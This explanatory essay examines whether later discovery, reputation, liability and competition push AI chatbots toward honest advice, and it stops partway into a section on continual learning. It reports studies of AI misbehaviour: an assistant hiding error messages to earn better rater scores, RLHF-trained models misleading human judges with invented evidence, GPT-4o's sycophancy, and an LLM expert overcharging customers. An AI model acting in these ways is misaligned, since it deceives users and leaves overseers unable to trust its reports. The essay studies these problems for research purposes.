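The effects of bad financial advice often take a long time to appear. Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into a pension fund that a chatbot recommends, and the fund grows by 3.5% a year after charges. A nearly identical fund with lower charges would have grown by 4.5%. After 30 years, the saver has about $28,000 instead of about $37,000. The advice has cost them a quarter of the final sum. They could have compared the charges at any time, but every statement showed a healthy gain, so nothing prompted them to. By the time they retire, the chatbot's developer will long since have replaced the model that gave the advice.

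Personal advice can be even harder to judge. A user describes a quarrel with a sister, and the chatbot agrees that the sister is being unreasonable and suggests breaking off contact. The user does so, and the two never speak again. The relationship may have been beyond repair, or the advice may have ended it. The user's account was probably one-sided, and they may remember the outcome as proof that they were right.

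Some bad advice on these subjects does surface quickly. A dangerous dose of a medicine can make someone ill within hours. If a chatbot invents a tax deduction, the tax authority has the records and a motive to find the mistake. Discovery depends on whether a machine can test the answer, whether someone gains by exposing the error, or whether the resulting failure can be traced to its source. Even a serious error can last indefinitely if it has none of these features.

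The claim that later discovery will make AI systems honest has a problem. Errors tend to surface soonest in code and mathematics, where developers depend least on human approval to train these systems. They depend on it more for advice, where a user's later experience often reveals least about whether the answer was right.

A developer could still learn things that no single user can. In the back-pain example, a trial with about 300 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 80% recovery. But someone would have to assign the advice at random and ask everyone a month later how they felt, because a record of the conversations would show only that people liked the answer.

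## Do people stop using an AI that has misled them?

A shopper who learns that a store's chatbot was wrong to call their new television 8K may stop using the chatbot, or may complain and keep using it. If the shopper stays, the false answer has cost the seller nothing. The market therefore discourages misleading answers only if enough deceived customers leave and their future business is worth more than the seller gains by misleading them.

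### What a lost customer costs

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out a theory of repeat business in 1981, and Carl Shapiro developed it in 1983. In this theory, a seller can make a quick profit by passing off poor quality as good, and will hold back only if returning customers are worth more than that profit.

As before, honesty pays if the expected cost of discovery outweighs the gain $g$ from a false answer. Here that cost is lost business: the customer discovers the error with probability $q$ and, having discovered it, leaves with probability $l$. A customer who stays brings the seller a margin of $m$ in every future period. The seller values a dollar next period at only a fraction $d$ of a dollar now, partly because the customer might leave for some other reason. The customer's future business is then worth

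$$V = md + md^2 + md^3 + \dots = \frac{md}{1-d},$$

and honesty pays when

$$q \times l \times V \ge g.$$

With $m=1$, $d=0.9$ and $g=0.5$, the customer's future business is worth 9. If every customer who discovers a false answer leaves, honesty is more profitable when customers discover more than about 6% of false answers. If a fifth of them leave, the threshold rises to about 28%. If only 5% leave, the seller loses 0.45 per false answer even if customers discover every one, which is less than the 0.5 it gains.

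The margin matters too. If competition cut $m$ to 0.1 and left $g$ unchanged, $V$ would fall to 0.9, and more than half of all false answers would have to lead a customer to leave. A seller with no margin has no future profit to protect, so Klein and Leffler's theory implies that buyers must pay somewhat more than cost for quality they can't judge in advance.

The formula leaves out everyone except the deceived customer. A customer who warns ten friends may cost the seller much more than $V$. But if three chatbots mislead people equally often, each loses customers to the other two and gains some of theirs, so their developers may notice little loss.

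### How people react when they see an AI fail

Experiments can measure how much people keep relying on an AI after seeing it make mistakes, which is close to $l$. In an early example, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a stated level of confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and all highly confident.

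After seeing a run of confident errors, participants bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that had not seen those errors. The gap was still there in the last 20 rounds. The errors also made people worse at telling when the system was right, so they distrusted some correct answers. But when other participants saw only one confident error, the drop in bets was not statistically significant.

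Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied reliance in real conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

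In one version of the experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. A bad record made the chatbot less persuasive on this question only among participants who had learned the right answer after every conversation. In that group, the chatbot with the perfect record persuaded 67% and the one with the terrible record 21%. Among participants who never learned the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, which was not a significant difference.

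Even then, participants did not always stop following the chatbot's answers. In another version, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, and 61% adopted the chatbot's answer after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong. This overstates the chatbot's influence, because Jones and colleagues calculate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

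People may judge an AI's record more harshly than a person's. Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers and told participants the right answer after each conversation. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after getting half the questions wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. This lends some support to the reputation argument, since it suggests that an AI can lose a good deal of trust by making errors.

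But these experiments probably make people look more responsive to errors than they are in ordinary use. The feedback was immediate and indisputable, and the bad chatbots were wrong half the time or always. Someone whose assistant is wrong once in twenty answers has more reason to keep using it. On the other hand, participants had no rival chatbot to switch to, and some might have switched if they had.

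Users may also forgive an error they think is an honest mistake. Participants who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot knew that it was often wrong. When Jones and colleagues asked them why, the participants thought it was about equally likely that the chatbot had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorts people's reactions to different kinds of mistake. When a chatbot had made something up, about 18% of reactions expressed distrust, 15% anticipated a change in how the person would use AI, and 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes. If we took the 15% as $l$ in the example above, customers would have to discover 36% of false answers before honesty became the better strategy. The true value of $l$ could easily be lower, because changing how one uses a chatbot may just mean checking it more, and people don't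 always do what they expect to do.

### Distrust without departure

Programmers are a good test of whether distrust drives people away, because they see so many of AI's mistakes. In annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

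These answers are compatible. A programmer who expects errors can run the code, fix what is wrong and still save time. Some programmers also have little choice, like those in the study by He and colleagues, whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. And a programmer who is fed up with one assistant may switch to another, which would hurt the first assistant's developer without lowering the overall usage figure. We therefore can't work out $l$ for any particular product from the surveys, but they do show that widespread distrust need not shrink the market.

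Users sometimes threaten to leave, and their complaints can influence developers. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

But the protesters were objecting to the loss of GPT-4o, not to false answers. Many of them missed its warmth and personality. An update a few months earlier had made the model overly agreeable, but OpenAI had already withdrawn that update, and some people had practical reasons to object, such as work that depended on the old model. The protests therefore don't show that the protesters wanted flattery. Protesters are also an unusually committed minority. Still, if users leave more readily over a colder manner than over an error, the threat of losing them pushes a developer towards pleasing answers.

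### Markets in which the seller knows more

Economists have studied the same problem with doctors, mechanics and other sellers of credence goods, which are goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. In two recent papers, language models take part in a standard laboratory version of such a market.

Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer gains 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and pays the price either way. Customers can instead stay away and receive 1.6. An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), by giving the expensive one for a small problem, or by charging the high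 price for the cheap treatment (overcharging).

The researchers then changed the rules. Under *verifiability*, the customer can see which treatment the expert used, so the expert can't overcharge. Under *liability*, the expert has to solve the problem.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the market for a single round, with human customers facing either human experts or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei instructed the model to maximise the earnings of the person it represented. When neither rule applied, the model always used the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Most human experts were honest even though cheating would have earned them more, but about 30% intended to cheat at least one customer.

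Customers were rightly warier of the AI. Without verifiability or liability, 66% chose to see a human expert, but only 44–50% chose an AI one. Verifiability did little to help. Under liability, 77–78% took part with either kind of expert, and the AI market produced as much total value as the human one. Liability ensured that customers got their problems solved, but the AI still overcharged whenever it could.

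Customers' choices also changed sharply when they could see the goal an AI had been given. In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When the goals were hidden and neither rule applied, 53% of the customers who went to an expert chose an AI that served only the expert, probably because its prices were lower. When the goals were visible, only 11% did, and the share choosing an AI that maximised both sides' combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Erlei's customers could rely on the stated goals being true, but people reading a company's description of its own chatbot have no such guarantee.

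Experts can't build a reputation in a one-round market, so Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the market for 16 rounds, with the language model GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers. In some markets, customers could recognise an expert they had used before. They also saw their own earnings after each round, so a customer with an unsolved problem could tell that the expert had under-treated it. This made $q$ in the formula high for this kind of fraud, and the experiment tested whether customers would leave.

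In Erlei and Meub's experiment, customers mostly kept going back to experts that had misled them. Experts instructed to maximise their own earnings under-treated nearly every customer with a big problem, whether or not customers could recognise them. In the markets with recognisable experts, the four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, when they could have earned $102 by staying away. They kept coming back because the prices were low. When the experts were given no particular goal, under-treatment was somewhat less common if customers could recognise them, and customers earned $184 instead of $103.

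The experts' goals mattered far more than their reputations. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to care about fairness or about combined earnings, the under-treatment rate fell to between 2% and 6% in markets without verifiability. This is encouraging for efforts to train honest models directly, but it gives little support to the idea that customers will keep models honest.

Software customers may be easier to deceive than people. Erlei and Meub compare their results with an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in which people played both the customers and the experts in nearly the same market. When those customers could recognise experts, under-treatment fell from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%. Human customers disciplined the experts somewhat, but most of the fraud remained.

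Reputation might work better outside the laboratory. In both experiments, customers could learn only from their own experience, whereas real customers can read reviews. Erlei cites a field experiment on repair services by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in which online ratings improved outcomes. The laboratory markets also had a known last round, after which experts no longer needed a good reputation, but an AI company has no set date when it will stop doing business.

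Liability has an advantage over reputation because it doesn't depend on the customer leaving. If a seller also has to pay a penalty $F$ whenever a customer discovers a false answer, honesty pays when

$$q(lV + F) \ge g.$$

In the earlier example with $l$ at 5%, the seller did no better by being honest, even when customers were certain to discover false answers. With a penalty of 0.55, honesty is the better choice if customers discover half of the false answers. If they discover only a tenth, the penalty has to be 4.55, about nine times what the seller gained.

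The rules of the laboratory game enforced liability perfectly, but Erlei and Meub point out that real customers often can't prove that an expert was negligent or dishonest. Someone whose back is still sore after following a chatbot's advice would have the same difficulty. Verdon's argument that liability will make businesses demand reliable AI is therefore strongest where a customer can show both the error and the harm.

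### Does competition help?

Even if few customers leave after an error, rival developers might compete to offer the most truthful model. Two papers on competition between AI systems reach nearly opposite conclusions about this.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winners. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

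They then measured how often the trained model beat the untrained one, and used another AI to look for claims that the source material did not support. The table gives the results for the version with audience comments.

| Task | Model | Contests won by the trained model | Messages with false or unsupported claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
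| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False statements became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

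The increases are smaller than El and Zou's headline percentages make them seem. They report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is a change from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches. Three more misleading pitches in a thousand can't explain why the model won nearly 56% of its contests, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Competition for approval usually increased falsehood in these experiments, but Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

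*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competition can serve users well even if no provider shares their interests. One example is a doctor choosing among AI systems that recommend drugs. Each system promotes patients' recovery but also favours its own company's drugs. No system is trustworthy alone, but their biases differ and cancel out on average if every company takes part.

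More precisely, let $u(a,y)$ be the user's benefit from taking action $a$ when the facts are $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the benefit to provider $i$. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the providers' benefits always comes close to the user's:

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1, and $c$ is a constant. In one version of their model, the user evaluates all the providers and signs up with the one that offers the highest expected benefit. Once the market has settled, the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a provider that shared the user's interests perfectly.

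To prove this, suppose the user were doing worse than that. Any provider could then win the user by behaving as a perfectly aligned one would. In a settled market no provider can gain by changing its behaviour, so each must do at least as well under the present outcome as under the aligned one. The weighted average of their benefits must therefore be at least as high too. But that average nearly matches the user's own benefit, so the user can't be doing much worse, which contradicts the assumption.

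Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable averages exist. They created 100 AI film raters, mostly by rewording one set of instructions, and compared their ratings with those of real audiences. The best weighted average had 71% less error than the best single rater. In small simulated markets, adding a second provider usually helped the user substantially.

The papers differ most in what the person choosing knows. El and Zou's simulated customers see two pitches and pick the more appealing one. They never receive the product, so they can't discover an error, and $q$ is zero. Collina and colleagues' user knows how every provider's model behaves and picks the one that will do the most good, so a misleading pitch can't win that user. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is highly stylised and assumes people use AI systems optimally and draw the right conclusions from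 what they learn.

The two papers also give providers different goals. El and Zou reward a model for being chosen. In Collina and colleagues' model, providers care about what the user goes on to do, and their biases have to offset one another. Offsetting biases are plausible for rival drug companies, but less so for chatbots trained on human approval, which may all lean towards agreeing with the user.

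Adding more providers doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose every shopping assistant earns a commission worth 0.2 on the user's scale whenever the user buys something. The weighted average of their benefits includes the whole commission, whatever weights we choose. The best choice of $c$ can only halve the resulting error, which leaves $\varepsilon$ at 0.1. The user could still lose up to 0.2, the full value of the commission.

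Some buyers come fairly close to Collina and colleagues' ideal user. A law firm can test several assistants on old cases whose citations it has already checked, then sign a contract with the most accurate. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel with a sister has no known answers to test against, and will probably choose the chatbot that seems most understanding.

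## Are training signals collected before the consequences appear?

A developer can correct a model without losing customers if what people discover about its answers gets into the training data. But developers often collect the data long before people discover whether the answers were good. Suppose a chatbot recommends an exercise for a sore back. The user can rate the answer immediately but won't know for about a month whether the pain has gone. If the advice were about a pension, the user might not know for 30 years whether it was good.

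OpenAI and Meta have disclosed some of the signals they collect before the consequences appear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several for ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes signals from Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes signals from the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and company.

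| Time since the advice | What the user can know | What OpenAI or Meta has collected |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Whether the answer sounds right | Thumbs up or down, heart reactions, choices between two answers, whether the user writes again within 10 minutes |
| Days | Whether the exercise hurts | Ratings and usage in trials of a new model, whether users return daily |
| One to two weeks | Whether the back feels better so far | Whether a new user is still active 8–14 days after starting |
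| A month or more | Whether the pain has gone, but not whether the exercise helped | Whether users return monthly |

None of these signals records whether the back got better, but developers don't reward only these signals. OpenAI says it also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. A physiotherapist who knows the research can mark down a harmful exercise immediately, because it has already harmed other patients. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging conversations, as part of an effort to respond better to people in distress. Experts can draw on past outcomes only where someone has studied the question, and no one has studied how one user's quarrel with a sister will turn out.

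### Late signals have less influence on training

The earliest signals can affect training most directly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. When the researchers gave this prediction substantial weight in training, the chatbot received 28% more hearts in a live test. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Models trained too hard for hearts also repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

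Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, because they found data on users' behaviour noisy even after filtering. They used two user signals to help choose training examples: a thumbs-up, and whether the person kept chatting within 10 minutes.

Signals that take days to collect usually help a developer choose between finished models. In an *A/B test*, the developer gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Nie and colleagues ran each test for seven days and found that seven of eight new versions increased engagement. OpenAI also runs tests on small groups of users, which measure ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

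Han and colleagues looked at users' activity in the second week, but only to decide which immediate reaction to reward. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active on days 8–14 were 8% higher. This is equivalent to a chance of staying of about 52% instead of 50%. The link is modest, and it may exist because people who already like chatbots both give more hearts and stay longer.

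A user's decision to return is hard to use as a reward because, unlike a heart reaction to a single answer, it may reflect dozens of answers, along with the user's workload and the quality of rival products. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback began with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company wanted to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and among other changes it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

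For example, suppose a candid answer scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 3 points lower on the user-feedback reward. If user feedback has half the weight of the main reward, the candid answer wins by 0.5 points. If that weight rises to 0.8, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 points, although the scores themselves have not changed.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company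 went ahead because the users who had tried the model liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users started complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

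OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to revise its feedback methods to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account of 2 May, it called the launch the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a model over its behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

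OpenAI has since said little about how it has carried out its promise on long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, the only measure of long-term usefulness it named was whether people return. That December, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback.

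OpenAI had relied on such feedback before. According to other passages from the same article, quoted on ziyunli's personal website, ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers. Engineers kept training GPT-4o on these choices although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Altman's instruction did not necessarily break the earlier promise, because a company can use immediate feedback more carefully without abandoning it. In October 2026, the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. A developer could do that with written rules and tests, without waiting to see how any advice turns out.

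### How well did discovery work?

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though its own tests had favoured the model and reversing the launch was embarrassing. This is some evidence for the view that errors will be discovered and punished. The company also says it was monitoring user feedback that weekend, so ratings may have contributed to the decision.

But this fault was unusually easy to see. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and many could recognise flattery as soon as they read it and post examples that others would understand. The approval signals collected before launch had supported releasing the model, while the warnings came from staff who tried it and, later, from public complaints.

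A milder form of the fault lasted longer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had the problem. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. GPT-5, a new default model that validated users less, arrived only in August. Altman and other leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

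Measuring longer-term satisfaction might not have exposed the problem either. Users came back to the rejected version more often during the test, so a developer who used daily visits instead of thumbs-up ratings would still have favoured it. Over a longer test, people might have grown tired of the flattery or become attached to it.

Timing may also not have been the main cause. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. A stranger has less reason to enjoy praise for someone else's business idea. If this is right, a developer could reduce flattery by having a stranger rate the answer, even immediately, though the stranger still wouldn't know whether the back exercise had worked.

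### What raters don't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study raters who see only part of what an AI system does. In their model, a rater guesses what happened from the visible part and prefers whichever behaviour seems to have the better result on average. Let $G$ be the true value of what happened and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value a rater would expect from the visible part. RLHF then trains the system to make $G_{\text{obs}}$ high. The rater overestimates the result by

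$$\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$$

and underestimates it by

$$\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a system's behaviour with a reference, such as the truly best behaviour. In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better to raters than the reference does, and they overestimate its results more on average. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the system's results less than the reference's, but its true results are worse. A doctoral student would be overjustifying if they spent a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they had worked, when a 15-minute summary would have left time to plan the next week.

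They illustrate both faults with an AI assistant that installs software and a rater who sees only a log. The assistant first installs a driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which earns another 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. After a failure, the assistant can also hide the error message. We can set the penalty for hiding a failure at a further 5 points and the chance of success at 50%. If the log shows only the driver, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is hiding a failure and an 80% chance that it stopped after the driver.

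| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try the package and report any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the package and hide any error | 1 | 5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater although honest reporting is worth more, so RLHF trains the model toward deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater would fix this. If the rater thought there was a 60% chance of a hidden failure, hiding errors would look worth only 3, and honest reporting would look better.

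But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the package has only a 20% chance of installing correctly. The assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1, because trying the package and reporting any error is worth −1 on average. But a rater with 60% suspicion values stopping at −5, because the short log looks like a cover-up. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid seeming dishonest.

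Lang and colleagues prove that behaviour that looks as good as possible to the rater but isn't optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with truly optimal behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes that raters weigh their uncertainty sensibly, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic. It doesn't establish how often these faults occur or how much harm they do.

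Raters can't see the later consequences of advice, just as they can't see a deleted error message, so the same reasoning applies to both. An immediate rating of the back exercise is a prediction of how well it will work, and the answer itself can inflate that prediction, as with the shopper's rating of the store's chatbot.

In theory, later discovery could also help even if nobody revises old ratings. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew exactly how a system behaves and reasoned perfectly, their judgments of how well it did would be right on average, even if they saw nothing of the individual case. News of past failures could move real raters a little closer to that ideal. But they would need to distrust the right answers by the right amount, and the experiments on checking suggest that people are poor at telling which answers to doubt.

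### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in an early experiment with real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for the answers. The other was to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

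Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The judges also accepted more of the wrong outputs. Their acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% for wrong programs. For wrong answers about the passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

The judges put slightly more effort into the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. But the programs had become harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one case, people rejected a program from the untrained model that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, then approved one from the trained model that passed only 26.8%. The trained question-answering model had also learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence.

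Short deadlines may not fully explain the result. One of the question-answering reward models learned from people who had judged without a time limit, and training with it still produced a more misleading model. For programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check. Developers who can run the full set of tests have little reason to use such a weak reward. The experiment shows that training for approval can make errors harder to see, but it used small models and only two tasks, so we can't infer from it how often this happens in current products.

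When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A developer who learned the truth about enough answers could therefore do much better than one who relied on quick judgements. But Wen and colleagues had the correct answers before training began, while a chatbot's developer may have to wait for them. One proposal for avoiding the wait is to simulate the consequences.

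### Errors in models that no longer exist

By the time the consequences are known, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

OpenAI has continued to change its models at a similar pace since then. It updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Later that year, TechRadar reported that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which had encouraged people to keep chatting. By October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) described changes to GPT-6 Pro.

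Suppose a model stays in service for $T$ days and gives advice at a steady rate, and each piece of advice takes $D$ days to show its effects. If $D$ is less than $T$, the share of results that appear while the same model is still in service is

$$\frac{T-D}{T}.$$

For a model that lasts six weeks, this is 88% for a television that arrives after five days, 29% for a back exercise that takes 30 days, and zero for the pension. The first two figures are overestimates, because the developer also needs time to collect the results and retrain the model.

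Evidence about a model remains useful after the model is replaced, because the new model often learns from much of the same data and may well repeat the old one's mistakes. If a trial finds that an exercise slows healing, the developer can lower the reward for recommending it, whichever model first recommended it. Nie and colleagues use conversations with each version to train the next. The sycophancy in OpenAI's March and April updates shows that a fault can survive from one version to another, so a lesson learned from the first would have helped with the second.

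Han and colleagues provide some evidence that old feedback can predict reactions to new models. They used their reward model to score the answers of ten successive versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to get hearts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. But people's taste in friendly answers may be more stable than the mistakes models make. For example, a record of the legal cases one model invented won't include the different cases its successor invents, although training on that record might still teach the successor to check that a case exists.

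Old data can also lose value as a model's behaviour changes. Nie and colleagues rebuilt one of their main training sets from the most recent conversations with each update, to keep it close to what the current model would say. Data about consequences can never be that recent. It is likely to help most with errors that persist across many versions, such as underestimating the effect of fund charges, and least with errors the next version would have stopped making anyway.

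## Can models learn from what users say and experience later?

A shopper who finds out that a new television isn't 8K might go back to the chat and complain, or might return the set without telling the chatbot. Either event could give the developer information that the original rating lacked. A complaint depends on what the shopper knows and chooses to say, but the store can record a return even if the shopper never explains it. Researchers have trained models on both kinds of evidence, users' reactions and measured outcomes.

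### How a follow-up message becomes a training signal

People often reveal what they think of an answer in their next message, for example by reporting that a program crashed or by repeating an instruction. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on these messages without asking anyone for a rating.

Their method starts with the conversation so far, $x$, the model's answer, $y$, and the user's next message, $o$. A language model writes an answer one word (or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next word a probability. The researchers show the model the same conversation again, this time with the user's next message added as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. It rescores the old one, which shows how likely it would have been to choose each word had it known what the user would say. The training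 signal for the $i$-th word is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the word and $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. If the follow-up cuts a word's probability from 50% to 10%, the signal is about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. If the probability rises from 20% to 40%, the signal is about +0.7, and training makes the word more likely.

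In one example, a user asked for a more formal version of a work email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative signals. When the user instead changed the subject to multiplication, the signals were close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models, taken from a collection selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, improved slightly on all five main tests. Its win rate in AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less, and its score on the hard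 questions fell a little.

The training did not make Qwen3-8B measurably more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 36.6% before and 36.5% after. This is unsurprising, because most follow-up messages arrive long before the consequences of an answer do. The researchers call the rescored probabilities "hindsight", but they reflect only the next message. When the researchers also tested whether models could adapt to simulated users' tastes, they told the AI judge to consider style and ignore factual accuracy.

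This method should make the false claim less likely if the shopper comes back to say that the television isn't 8K, but it will probably reinforce the claim if the shopper writes "Great, I'll buy it". Even a change of subject sometimes produced a weakly positive signal, particularly for words the model had been unsure about, so the method could mildly reinforce an error that nobody notices.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward implied by the user's reactions. The method therefore still trains for approval, though a user's message is more informative than a thumbs-down because it can identify which word was wrong. The researchers warn that training on follow-up messages may reward misleading answers.

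### Nightly lessons from customers' reactions

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used 127 simulated deployments to study what happens when small models keep learning from reactions for weeks or months. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online store, where a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 shopping requests a day. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts had succeeded, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat those attempts.

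The first experiment compared judges. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on shopping tasks it never practised.

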